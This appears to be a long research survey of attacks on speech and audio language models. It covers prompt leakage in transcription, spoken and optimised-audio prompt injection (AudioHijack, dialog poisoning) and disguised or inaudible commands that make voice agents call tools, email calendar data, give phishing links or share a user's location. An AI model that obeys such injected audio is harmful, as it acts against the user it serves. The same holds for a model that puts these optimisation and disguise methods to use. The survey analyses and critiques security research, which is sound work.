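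Transcripts can contain other text that nobody spoke. *GPT-4o-transcribe returns transcription text that appears to be completely different* describes a user who submitted a recording of more than 14 minutes and received unrelated text, such as a guide to installing a version of the game Doom. The user had no trouble with a two-minute file.

OpenAI's *Speech to text* guide now lists the GPT-4o transcription models as deprecated, with the same shutdown date as whisper-1. These reports do not cover the replacement, gpt-transcribe.

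An experiment on a much smaller model suggests a possible cause. In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) connected a Whisper encoder to a language model with 135 million parameters. They found that the deeper layers gave more attention to the audio when the model produced correct words, whereas nearly all the attention in every layer went to text when it invented words.

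Noise and music contain no words to transcribe, so a model could similarly take words from the prompt instead. But Yan and colleagues did not test prompt leakage, and the text in their measurements included both the prompt and the words the model had already written. They reduced inserted words from 3.69% to 0.74% by giving the language model a more direct connection to the audio and extra information about timing. Larger language models made fewer errors overall but scored worse on invented words.

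### Untrusted text in the prompt

When an application fills the prompt with other people's text, an attacker has a second way to influence the transcript. For example, a developer using gpt-transcribe might take the free-form context from a meeting invitation or the keywords from participants' display names, and strangers can write both.

Dictation software can collect such text automatically. Raycast's *Dictation* manual describes an App Context setting that reads the active app, including visible text near the selected field, and passes it to the transcription model. If someone dictates a reply to an email, that text could include the sender's message. Raycast discards the context after each request, which protects the user's privacy, but the text can still influence the transcript.

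The text can do harm without containing a command. Speech recognition researchers have long known of over-biasing, in which a system inserts words from a supplied list that nobody spoke. OpenAI warns developers to check for this when they supply keywords. Someone who got a name onto the list might therefore get it into the transcript. To counter over-biasing, *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training the model with irrelevant words in the list and rewarding it when it leaves out words that are not in the correct transcript.

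OpenAI also forbids angle brackets and line breaks in keywords, perhaps because they could make a keyword look like part of the surrounding prompt. That rule would not stop an ordinary name used as a keyword from appearing in the transcript when nobody said it.

When text and speech conflict, a model may follow the text even if it was instructed to follow the speech. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the wrong source 1.6% of the time when both sources were written, and 16.6% of the time when it should have followed audio over text.

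The extra context may not even improve accuracy. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which context in the prompt made no detectable difference to word error rate on one collection of oral-history recordings. Developers are nevertheless adding more text inputs. The model in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) accepts earlier context, two kinds of keyword and instructions for polishing the transcript.

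### Do spoken instructions carry less authority?

Models may obey an instruction less often when they hear it than when they read it. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tested this as a defence against prompt injection, where somebody plants instructions in material a model has to process. Their main method turns untrusted text into an image, but in a smaller experiment they turned it into speech.

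The models had to answer questions about documents that contained planted instructions to call a software tool. The test used four document tasks, 14 target tools and seven fixed ways of presenting the instruction, for a total of 392 combinations. An attack counted as successful if the model called the targeted tool, even with the wrong details. The user's request was always text, while the document was either text or synthetic speech without a transcript.

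| Model | Form of the document | Attack success (%) | Correct answers under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio mini | Text | 27.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-Audio mini | Speech | 1.3 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | Text | 50.5 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | Speech | 15.8 | 93.4 |

The models still answered most questions correctly, so the planted instructions did not fail simply because the models could not understand the speech. Qwen's drop was probably larger than the table shows, because its provider's software blocked 56 of the text attacks before they reached the model. The published rate matches 198 successes in all 392 trials, so about 59% of the 336 attacks that got through succeeded.

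Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Models learn to follow instructions mostly from written examples, while speech usually appears as material to transcribe. To test this explanation, the team trained three models to follow harmless instructions shown as images. Attacks hidden in images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Training a voice assistant to take spoken requests could similarly make spoken attacks succeed more often, though the team did not test this.

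The paper describes the audio result as a proof of concept and does not recommend deploying it. Speech synthesis adds delay and cost and limits the length of the text, and GPT-Audio mini answered fewer questions correctly when the document was spoken. The audio test covered only two models and used only fixed attacks. In the image tests, people and software searched for better attacks, and at least one attack succeeded against one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in 97.8% of cases.

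The method would not help a transcription service, because the untrusted material already arrives as speech. The results also don't measure how often models obey speech they are transcribing, since the models tested were answering questions and could call tools.

*Hearing is Believing?* (2026) found that speech can influence models more easily than text. In its tests on mathematics problems, converting misleading remarks from text to speech raised Qwen2-Audio's susceptibility score from 40.5 to 79.6 and GPT-4o mini's from 2.2 to 14.4. This result may be the opposite of the earlier one because these remarks were part of the user's own request, whereas the planted instructions in the documents competed with a written request.

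If models give written instructions more authority than spoken ones, applications that reuse earlier transcripts could undo that protection. A spoken instruction that the model correctly transcribes in one part of a meeting would return as text in the prompt for the next part.

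## Can a doctored recording make a voice assistant act against its user?

An attacker can alter a recording so that a speech language model acts against the person who submits it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, models asked about an altered recording instead searched the web, downloaded a file or emailed the user's calendar entries to a stranger. The method, AudioHijack, succeeded on average 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour. The attacker needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. The team tested the models directly, without the software that surrounds them in a finished product.

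### When the user is the victim

In an audio jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) note in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* that usually only the attacker sees the resulting text, so people dispute how much harm jailbreaks can do at scale.

In audio prompt injection, the victim is an innocent user who wants, for example, a meeting transcribed or a song identified.

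A doctored recording can reach the model when the user uploads a podcast or video, or when a participant in an online meeting sends altered sound through their own microphone channel. Chen and colleagues also mention self-hosted agents that fetch media from web pages and messages on their own, so the user doesn't have to choose the file.

Access to tools matters much more in this attack than in a jailbreak. Users can already read their own calendars and send their own email, but a stranger who takes control of the assistant gains those powers. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not help, because the hijacked response may not break any safety rule. Sending an email, for example, is not inherently harmful.

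### The first demonstrations

The idea goes back to *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), in which Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues at Cornell Tech attacked PandaGPT, an open model that accepts text, images and sound.

Two simpler approaches failed. Adding a spoken command to the recording had no effect on PandaGPT. The team also considered changing the sound until its encoded form matched that of a written instruction, but sound and text occupy different regions of the model's vector space. PandaGPT's encoder also reduces a whole recording to one vector, the same size as the language model's vector for a single token, which leaves little room for a sentence.

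So they optimised the sound for its effect on the model's output:

$$\min_{\delta}\;L\big(M(x_1,\,a+\delta),\,w\big)$$

Here *a* is the original recording, δ is the change to it, *x*₁ is the user's first request and *M* is the model. The loss *L* is small when the model is likely to output *w*, the attacker's chosen text. The attacker does not know *x*₁, so they substitute requests that a user might make.

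If *w* is an instruction, it can also affect later replies. A chatbot receives the earlier conversation again with each new request, so the second reply depends on the first:

$$y_2=M(x_1,\,a+\delta,\,y_1,\,x_2),\qquad y_1=w$$

By this point the instruction is written text in the model's previous reply. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this dialog poisoning. In one audio example, PandaGPT followed an instruction to mention Italy in its replies. In another, which needed only one reply, it output a phishing message.

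These were proofs of concept, with no measured success rate. The team set no limit on how much the sound could change, and a user could read the planted instruction in the first reply.

Later models understood speech better, and some could be misled by ordinary spoken words. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues (2025) gave five models a written question about a recorded passage and inserted a different question into the audio. Without a defensive prompt, GPT-4o's audio model resisted the inserted question in 3% of trials and Qwen2-Audio in 10%. SALMONN resisted in 48%, Qwen-omni-turbo in 92% and Phi-4-Multimodal in 94%.

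Answering the wrong question is a mild failure, and the inserted questions were on the same subject as the passage. That may be why the results differ so much from those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that GPT-Audio mini obeyed only 1.3% of spoken instructions to call a tool, though the two teams also tested different models. In any case, a user who played the recording would hear the inserted question.

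Sadasivan and colleagues optimised short noises to make Qwen2-Audio write a wake phrase, a command to delete calendar events or a command to send money. The noises worked in all ten runs of each of 12 settings. But the model received no text prompt and no other sound, so the noise did not have to override a user's request. A run counted as a success if the model wrote the command, whether or not anything carried it out.

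Chen and colleagues say that only Bagdasaryan's team had explored third-party injection before them, but they overlook Sadasivan's work, which was explicitly about attacks on innocent users. The newer element in AudioHijack is that it combines a disguised change to the sound with tests on many requests the attacker has not seen.

### An instruction in the model's own response

AudioHijack's altered sound also makes the model begin its response with text the attacker chose, such as a sentence agreeing to send an email. After writing that sentence, the model is likely to call the email tool, much as Whisper tends to continue in English once its first word is English.

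The attack can work on models that were never trained to follow spoken requests, because they do not have to recognise the instruction as speech.

The attacker searches for an altered recording **x̂** that minimises three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,L\big(M(\hat{\mathbf{x}},c),r\big)}_{\text{chosen response}}+\alpha\underbrace{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}*h_0\rVert_2}_{\text{disguise}}+\beta\underbrace{\max(\kappa-W,0)}_{\text{attention}}$$

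The first term is small when the model is likely to produce the chosen response *r*. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over user requests *c* from a training collection *C*. Averaging over many requests favours a sound whose effect does not depend on the exact wording of any one request.

The third term adds a penalty whenever *W*, the average share of attention that the response gives to the audio, is below a minimum, κ. The constants α and β weight the second and third terms.

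An experiment on Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from Mistral, measured the effects of varied training requests and the attention term separately. Sounds trained on a single request caused the intended behaviour in only 18% to 65% of trials with new requests, compared with over 77% for sounds trained on many. Adding the attention term raised the rate by 11 to 33 percentage points for single-request sounds, but by only 1 to 14 points for sounds trained on many requests. Most of the attack's ability to handle new requests therefore seems to come from variety in the training requests.

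The second term disguises the change as reverberation, the reflections that follow a sound in a room. Convolution, written as ∗, imitates these reflections by adding many delayed and weakened copies of the sound. The term compares the altered recording with **x** ∗ *h*₀, the original recording with a room's echo pattern *h*₀ applied. AudioHijack adjusts that pattern separately for each short stretch of the recording, which hides the attack in small variations of the echo.

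Models that round sound to discrete tokens pose a further problem, because gradients cannot pass through a hard choice between codebook entries. Chen and colleagues let the model make its normal hard choices when it processed the sound, but calculated approximate gradients as if it had used a weighted mixture of entries.

### Thirteen models and six kinds of misbehaviour

The team tested 13 open models, each with roughly two to nine billion weights. For each chosen response, they altered a 15-second recording using 100 user requests, then tested it with 100 others. Some requests were typed and others were spoken.

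Five of the six kinds of misbehaviour needed no tools. In these, the model claimed it could not hear the audio, refused to help, stated a falsehood, gave the user a phishing link or adopted a strange persona. With two chosen responses for each kind, there were 13,000 trials.

The researchers checked whether the exact chosen text appeared in the output, and separately used three other language models to judge whether the response showed the intended behaviour. By the second measure, average success was between 84% and 94% for these five kinds.

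The sixth kind, tool misuse, was possible on only three of the models. Its averages ranged from 79% for a two-step task to 96% for a web search, so both ends of the published range come from those three models.

Some attacks succeed as soon as the model writes the attacker's chosen text. For example, a model that falsely says it cannot hear a recording is of little use to its user. Other attacks also depend on what the model writes next. Disinformation attacks were slightly less successful against VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni because these models sometimes corrected the false statement later in the response.

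Of the 13 models, SpeechGPT was the one on which the attack succeeded least often. Its responses contained the chosen text in 23% to 57% of cases, depending on the misbehaviour, and showed the intended behaviour in 15% to 42%. For the other 12 models, average success by either measure was at least 90%.

Chen and colleagues attribute SpeechGPT's resistance to its small audio vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which also use discrete tokens, have more than 16,300 each and were easy to hijack. With so few tokens, many small changes to the sound may leave the token unchanged and so have no effect. A very small vocabulary might therefore offer some protection, although the larger ones did not. But SpeechGPT differs from the other models in many ways, and nobody has tested one model with vocabularies of different sizes. A small vocabulary would also discard detail that the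 model needs to understand speech.

### From a sentence to a tool call

For the tool tests, the researchers used the system prompt to give Ultravox-v5, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini four tools: searching the web, downloading a file, reading a calendar and sending an email. Some of the chosen responses were tool calls in the structured format that software reads. Others described the action in ordinary words, and the model then had to write the call. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model completed the attacker's action.

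| Action | Form of the chosen response | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Structured call | 99 | 92 | 96 |
| Search the web | Ordinary words | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Download a file | Structured call | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| Download a file | Ordinary words | 86 | 78 | 89 |
| Read the calendar, then email it | Ordinary words | 95 | 83 | 59 |

Structured calls did better in five of the six comparisons, probably because they leave the model fewer details to fill in. The two-step task had no structured version because the email's contents depend on what the calendar tool returns.

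In the earlier test of plain speech, Phi-4-Multimodal ignored 94% of the questions that Hou and colleagues inserted into recordings, yet AudioHijack made it misuse tools in most trials. The tasks were different, but the results show that a model that ignores stray spoken questions can still be vulnerable to optimised sound.

Each percentage in the table is the product of three rates:

$$\text{success}=P_i\times P_s\times P_e$$

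*P*ᵢ is the share of trials in which the model called the tools. *P*ₛ is the share of those calls with valid syntax, and *P*ₑ is the share of the valid calls that ran with the right tool names and details. For Voxtral-Mini's two-step task, the calculation is:

$$0.63\times0.97\times0.96\approx0.59$$

In 100 trials, the model would make the calls in 63. About 61 of these would have valid syntax, and about 59 would do what the attacker wanted. Ultravox-v5 scored 0.96 × 1.00 × 0.99, or 0.95, on the same task. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first factor, how often each model makes the calls.

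That factor was low because Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The sound still controlled the response in most of these cases, since the chosen text appeared in 89% of all trials. Checking only the text would have overstated the rate of completed actions by 30 percentage points.

The model generated the confirmation request itself. The software around it did not require one, and the model often acted without confirmation. The experiment also does not show how many users would have agreed.

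A report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026), describes an attack on Google's Gemini assistant by the security firm SafeBreach. The firm hid a request in the link text of a notification. Gemini did not read link text aloud, so the user could hear a harmless message, answer "Yes" and unknowingly approve the hidden request. Google reduced the problem in November 2025 with a better content classifier.

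That attack used written text, not altered sound. But a spoken confirmation could fail in the same way after an audio attack, especially if the hijacked model words the confirmation question.

### A short segment in a long recording

Real recordings are often much longer than 15 seconds, so Chen and colleagues altered a 15-second segment within longer clips of company earnings calls and tried to make Gemma-3n respond that it could not hear the audio.

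| Length of the whole clip (minutes) | Success with a 15-second segment (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 |
| 3 | 85 |
| 5 | 76 |
| 7 | 73 |
| 9 | 63 |
| 10 | 58 |

The team suspected that the rest of the recording draws attention away from the segment. Doubling the segment to 30 seconds, or 5% of the ten-minute clip, raised the success rate back to 89%. An attacker who controls the whole file could therefore compensate by altering a longer segment.

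The result may not carry over to more serious attacks. Gemma-3n was the smallest of the 13 models, and the misbehaviour required only a short, fixed claim. Stealing calendar data requires two correct tool calls, and the team did not test that attack in long clips.

They also appear to have optimised each segment with the rest of its clip in place. Someone editing a podcast before publishing it can do this, but a participant in a live meeting cannot, because the other people have not spoken yet.

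### Would the user notice?

The measurements suggest that the change is faint, but the team ran no listening tests. On average, the difference between an altered recording and the original carried less than a seven-hundredth of the recording's energy. Speech altered by AudioHijack scored 3.16 on PESQ, a software estimate of how good a recording sounds to people, while speech with ordinary added noise scored at most 2.23. Music hid the changes especially well, partly because it often contains reverberation already.

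For AudioHijack, however, the "original" in these comparisons already had room echo added, so the scores measure only how far the attack departed from ordinary reverberation. A listener might well notice that a voice seems to be in a different room without finding this suspicious.

News coverage has claimed more than the evidence supports. In *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, the journalist Christian calls the altered audio "completely undetectable to the human ear". Establishing that would require a listening test, preferably one in which people also hear the original recording.

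### Agents from Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer as paid services. They made the recordings using open models that they ran themselves. For Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini, they used the open model of the same name. For Mistral's larger Voxtral Small, they reused the recordings made for Voxtral Mini. The table shows how often each service behaved as the attacker intended.

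| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal, Microsoft (%) | Voxtral Mini, Mistral (%) | Voxtral Small, Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses to help | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| States a falsehood | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Gives a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Adopts a persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

The first two columns are an easy test of transfer, because the attacker had a local copy of the same model or a very similar one. The researchers did not know the exact format the services use to present tools to the model, yet more than half of the tool attacks worked.

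Voxtral Small is a harder target. It shares its audio encoder with Voxtral-Mini, but its language model has 24 billion weights instead of three billion. Simple refusals transferred fairly well, but phishing links transferred poorly, probably because a link works only if the model reproduces the address exactly. The 41% rate for tool misuse suggests that a shared encoder can be enough for a serious attack. Ziv and colleagues had already shown that an attacker could control what Qwen2-Audio wrote by using only its encoder.

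For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers sent 50 trials that had already worked on their own models, so these percentages don't measure the chance that a random attempt would succeed. An attacker could also test sounds in advance and keep the best ones, but could not choose the user's request. In the rest of the study, each trial pairs a sound with a request. If the researchers also selected pairs here, the rates for ordinary users would be lower.

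Chen and colleagues reported the weaknesses to both companies. According to Christian, Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from IEEE Spectrum magazine. Microsoft replied that the study had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", and that developers can add further protection in their applications.

Microsoft's description is accurate, and the paper lists the lack of tests on complete platforms and devices as a limitation. An application might block unknown email addresses or withhold the tools from the model. Another might give the model more sensitive tools than the four in the experiment. The researchers tried several defences on the models themselves, and most did little to stop the attack.

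Christian imagines a video playing in the background and taking over a phone's assistant. The AudioHijack experiments did not test this either, because the researchers submitted their recordings as files instead of playing them aloud. Sound changes as it passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone.

### How much protection do secret weights give?

The attack needs gradients from the target model or a similar one, which limits it mainly to products built on open models. The paper reports no attacks on OpenAI's or Google's closed voice assistants, although it lists them among products that might be at risk. According to the paper, the sounds also do not yet transfer well between model families.

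Keeping a system private protects a company less if the system uses an open model. The results for Voxtral Small show that the attacker's copy need not match the target exactly. Nor does the attacker need to know the company's prompt, because they train the sound to work with many requests. But the experiments do not measure how much further training would weaken the attack, which matters for companies that adapt an open model to their own data before using it.

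As with muting, the attacker has to know which model a product uses or prepare recordings for several. Christian quotes Meng Chen, the lead author, telling IEEE Spectrum that making a signal takes only about half an hour. In the experiment with long recordings, which used two data-centre chips, the time rose from 32 minutes for a one-minute clip to 107 minutes for a ten-minute clip. Once a podcast or video contains the signal, the attacker needs to do nothing more to reach everyone who submits it to a vulnerable assistant.

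## Can an attacker without the model's weights do this across a room?

An attacker without the model's weights can do this at short range with spoken commands. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026), a team mostly from Hangzhou Dianzi University mixed disguised commands into a user's speech to a voice agent. The agents obeyed the attacker in about half of the trials, and some attacks also worked through a loudspeaker several metres away. There is much less evidence that the optimised segments that mute Whisper or switch its task would work in a room.

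An attacker in the room faces three obstacles:

- Without the model's weights, the attacker cannot compute gradients to tune a sound to the model.
- A loudspeaker, the room and a microphone all change the sound before it reaches the model.
- If the user is talking, the model receives the attacker's sound mixed with a voice it is supposed to follow.

Few experiments include all three. Chen and colleagues, for example, hijacked commercial services, but they made their recordings using open copies of the same or related models.

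### Disguised speech

The Hangzhou team did not need weights because their attack uses words, which the models can already interpret. The attacker alters a spoken command so that people are less likely to notice or understand it, while a model can still recover the words. If the attacker plays it during the user's own request, the assistant is already listening, so nobody has to wake it.

The team compared ten disguises, two of which use sound near or above the upper limit of human hearing. The idea is known from DolphinAttack (2017), which sent inaudible commands to voice assistants. Microphones distort such sound, which turns part of it back into ordinary speech. DolphinAttack needed specialised equipment, but in *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues used ordinary loudspeakers and microphones to carry speech that 32 listeners could not reliably distinguish from plain background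 sound.

Five other disguises distort the command until it resembles noise, clicks or whispering. The last three keep it audible but make it hard to follow by changing its speed or using a dialect or a foreign language.

Each command also began with one of six short phrases meant to make the model accept a change of task. Success ranged from 19.7% to 60.8% depending on the phrase.

### Results for eleven agents

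The team's benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, contains 2,160 attack samples in eight scenarios, including home control, banking and navigation. Synthetic voices spoke both the user's request and the attacker's command, and the team mixed the two digitally. The main results therefore cover the first and third obstacles but not the sound's travel through the air.

The next table shows how often each agent followed the attacker, averaged over the ten disguises, and how often it completed the user's request.

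| Agent | Followed the attacker (%) | Completed the user's request, no attack (%) | Completed the user's request, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.1 | 93.0 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7 | 82.0 | 36.8 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 56.4 | 79.5 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 55.6 | 82.0 | 26.3 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 53.1 | 87.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5 | 65.5 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 49.6 | 83.0 | 29.3 |
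| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45.1 | 93.5 | 34.6 |
| MiMo-Audio | 44.3 | 66.5 | 12.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 32.9 | 61.5 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.0 | 42.0 | 10.1 |

Agents that handled ordinary requests well also tended to follow the attacker's commands, with a correlation of about 0.79 between the first two columns of figures. The team suggests that better audio perception makes a model more sensitive to disguised commands. Flash-Lite followed the attacker's commands least often, but it completed only 42% of requests even without an attack, so its low score is poor evidence of security.

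But a capable model need not be this easy to hijack. Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed about as many ordinary requests as Gemini 3 Pro but followed the attacker in 45% of trials, compared with 69% for Gemini. The experiment does not explain the difference.

The choice of disguise mattered even more than the choice of model:

| Disguise | Followed the attacker, all agents (%) | Followed the attacker, Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Completed the user's request, all agents (%) |
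|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | 81.6 | 92.0 | 11.6 |
| Pulse | 75.5 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Foreign language | 72.4 | 90.5 | 17.1 |
| High frequency | 70.6 | 86.5 | 34.3 |
| Dialect | 56.2 | 70.5 | 27.8 |
| Noise texture | 49.0 | 74.0 | 18.1 |
| Changed speed | 42.3 | 78.5 | 27.1 |
| Spectral scramble | 33.0 | 66.0 | 33.1 |
| Spectral inversion | 7.6 | 26.0 | 42.2 |
| Whispered speech | 5.8 | 16.0 | 22.6 |

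Whispering and spectral inversion rarely worked, presumably because the models could not recover the words either. A foreign language worked well, but it fails as a disguise if the user speaks it.

The scores for DolphinAttack and high frequency need the most caution because both methods depend on a real microphone to turn the sound back into speech, and a digital mix has no microphone. These scores do not measure how much of the command a real device would pick up.

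### Competing with the user's voice

The agent sometimes obeyed both the attacker and the user. In the high-frequency trials, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker 86.5% of the time and completed the user's request 51% of the time. Those figures add up to 137.5%, so it must have done both in at least 37.5% of the trials. This is worse for the user than if the agent had obeyed only the attacker, because someone who gets the expected answer has little reason to look for a second action.

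More often, the attack kept the agent from completing the user's request. Agents completed 76% of requests without an attack and 25% with one. Whispered commands took control in only 6% of trials but still lowered the completion rate to 23%. Disrupting a request is evidently much easier than replacing it. The team did not report a comparison with harmless speech of the same loudness, which would show how much of the drop comes from two voices talking at once.

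They did measure the effect of overlap, defined as the share of the user's speaking time that the attack covers:

$$\rho=\frac{|T_{\text{attack}}\cap T_{\text{user}}|}{|T_{\text{user}}|}$$

*T* is the time span of each party's speech. Over 22,000 runs, the attacker's success stayed level or rose as the overlap grew, so an attacker need not wait for a pause. The team had strengthened the injected speech to help it survive being mixed with the user's, which may explain why the user's voice offered so little protection. When the attack covered more than three quarters of the user's request, agents often completed fewer than 20% of requests, which a user would probably notice.

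### What a tool call in a sandbox proves

The team gave the benchmark's agents more than 50 imitation tools, with no access to real accounts or devices, and recorded which tools they called. A language model, Qwen-Max, helped judge whether each agent's response and tool calls did what the attacker wanted. Three of the 11 agents also belong to the Qwen family, and the team warns that such a judge can be biased.

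These records are good evidence that, in successful trials, the model picked the attacker's words out of the mixed audio, treated them as a request and chose a tool to carry it out. Its training did not stop it from treating an unknown voice as the user's.

The published traces are weaker evidence of real harm. In one, the agent removed the limit on bank transfers, and in another it corrupted all of the user's media files. Few real products would give an assistant either function, and a bank would normally require a further check. A finished product may also suppress background voices before the sound reaches the model. The team says the traces do not prove that a real deployment would carry out the same actions.

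A demonstration on a commercial phone with working apps comes closer. The phone was a Doubao AI Smartphone, a Chinese device whose assistant can operate other apps. While the user made an ordinary request, a hidden command caused the phone to share its live location through a navigation app and text the link to the attacker. This is a single case, and it is unclear how noisy the room was, because the text describes a noisy office and the accompanying figure shows a quiet one. The researchers reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams but do not claim that either has confirmed or fixed the problem.

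### Distance and angle

The team also played the attacks aloud. They generally succeeded less often at greater distances, and the inaudible methods declined most. Commands in a foreign language declined less. In a test of three more models at two, three, four and five metres, these commands succeeded in 10 of 12 cases. One model resisted at three metres but not at four or five, which suggests that chance played a large part. The team describes these results as individual cases, not as a measurement of the attack's range.

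In another test, the researchers moved the loudspeaker around the device in 15-degree steps at a distance of half a metre, repeating each combination 20 times. The average success rate fell from 69% with the loudspeaker directly in front to 28% at a right angle. Some combinations of model and disguise still reached about 50% from the side.

The over-the-air average of 69% is higher than the digital benchmark's 49%, although air and a microphone normally make speech harder to recognise. The two tests must therefore have differed in other ways, such as the models used or the loudness of the attack, so comparing them doesn't show how much playing the attack through the air weakens it.

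The loudspeaker also appears to have played the user's speech and the attack together. In a real room, the user would usually be closer to the phone than the attacker, so the user's voice would have the advantage. The paper's description of its results as "realistic lower bounds" is hard to accept because the main benchmark leaves out the effects of the room and the angle test puts both voices half a metre from the microphone.

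### Did people notice?

Twenty volunteers from the team's own laboratory, aged 20 to 40 and with normal hearing, used the Doubao phone while the researchers injected commands. In sessions held indoors and outdoors, each volunteer completed ten trials with each of the three groups of disguises, for 600 judgements in total. The volunteers always asked for the weather and a travel route, and did not know when an attack would come or what form it would take.

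The researchers asked separately whether people noticed anything odd and whether they understood it:

- With inaudible commands, few people noticed or understood anything, and the phone carried out about 60% of the commands.
- Distorted commands often worked too, but many people noticed them. They would be easier to miss in a noisy place.
- With dialect, foreign speech and changed speed, people often heard a voice but did not grasp what it wanted.

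Hearing a strange voice may not protect a user who mistakes it for a passer-by or a nearby television. The study measured only what people heard, but a user who hears nothing might still see the phone open an unexpected app.

The paper describes no trials without an attack, which the researchers could have used to separate people who heard a sound from people who guessed there was one. Volunteers from a laboratory that studies audio attacks may also listen differently from the public. The equipment included a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, and was not easy to hide.

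It is also unclear how serious the injected commands were. According to the description of the experiment, they came from the benchmark, but according to the ethics statement, the researchers used only harmless ones. The 60% rate may therefore not apply to actions for which a phone has stricter protections, such as payments.

### Optimised sound through the air

Playing audio across a room is more likely to disrupt an optimised sound than a spoken command. Speech recognisers are trained on recordings made in all kinds of rooms, so they can still recognise a spoken command that has lost a lot of detail. An optimised sound may depend on exactly the detail that a loudspeaker or microphone changes.

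Attackers can prepare for this by simulating the journey. When Sadasivan and colleagues adapted their attack on Qwen2-Audio for playback, they distorted the sound at random during the search, which amounts to this objective:

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}}\;\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\log P(\mathbf{t}\mid A(\mathbf{x}),\mathcal{P})\big]$$

**x** is the attacker's sound, **t** is the text the attacker wants the model to produce, and 𝒫 is the text prompt. *A* is a random distortion, such as added noise or a shift in time, and 𝔼 means the average over many of them. Averaging makes the search favour sounds that work under most distortions, including ones that resemble a real room. Sadasivan and colleagues report that their sounds also worked when played aloud, but they had access to the model's weights.

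Their attempt to drown out a speaking user was less effective. In a digital test on 2,000 short clips, quiet optimised noise gave a word error rate of 28%, compared with 21% for random noise of the same loudness.

Optimised changes to speech can survive playback. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes a test in which 100 English sentences were played through a loudspeaker and recorded by smartphones indoors. The word error rate was 78.2% for the altered speech and 7.5% for the originals, so playback alone caused few errors. The test used one volume, and the phone always faced the loudspeaker. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) reports that a hidden trigger in a tampered model also worked across a metre of air, even when it came from a separate loudspeaker.

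In both cases, however, the attacker only had to spoil the transcript. Making a model produce a particular result is harder, especially when the model is unfamiliar. Jin and colleagues, who tested their privacy protection over the air as well as on files, found that different recognisers could turn the same protected speech into different text. That would defeat an attacker who needs a specific command or a change of task, though not one who wants any wrong transcript. Going unnoticed is also difficult, because people can typically hear attacks designed for playback, as Protopopov (2026) notes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*.

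The strongest evidence that sound optimised on one model can fool another through the air comes from outside speech recognition. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) attacked systems that identify everyday sounds. They used only public versions of CLAP, a family of models that relate sounds to written descriptions, and never queried their targets. They generated new sounds, such as a cat's meow that CLAP would take for a gunshot, rather than slightly altering existing recordings.

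Torp and colleagues played these sounds through a small loudspeaker on a noisy street and in a car, and recorded them with an iPhone. Audio Flamingo 2, whose encoder shares no weights with the models they used, gave the attacker's chosen answer 18% to 19% of the time. That is a substantial share for a model that correctly labelled only 40% to 49% of clean recordings. Slight alterations to existing recordings succeeded at most 11.8% of the time. They did not test speech recognition, and nobody was talking over the sounds.

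### Has anyone played a task-control segment aloud?

No published study appears to have played a task-control segment to Whisper or a speech language model through a loudspeaker. Raina and Gales, like Ma and colleagues, joined their segments to the recordings digitally, and *Muting Whisper* leaves the effects of distance, background noise and recording conditions to future research. Wu and colleagues ran the closest test, playing the one-second untranslation segment for Meta's Seamless models in a meeting room.

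The table compares these attacks by the obstacles that each test included.

| Test | Attacker's access | Played aloud? | User speaking at the same time? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-control segment, Whisper | Target's weights | No | No, sound comes before speech | 98% for French |
| Untranslation segment, Seamless | Target's weights | Yes, from one metre | No, sound comes after speech | 0% to 40%, depending on loudness |
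| Torp and colleagues, everyday sounds | Weights of public CLAP models | Yes | No | 18% to 19% |
| *Piggybacking on Perception*, benchmark | No weights | No | Yes | 49% on average |
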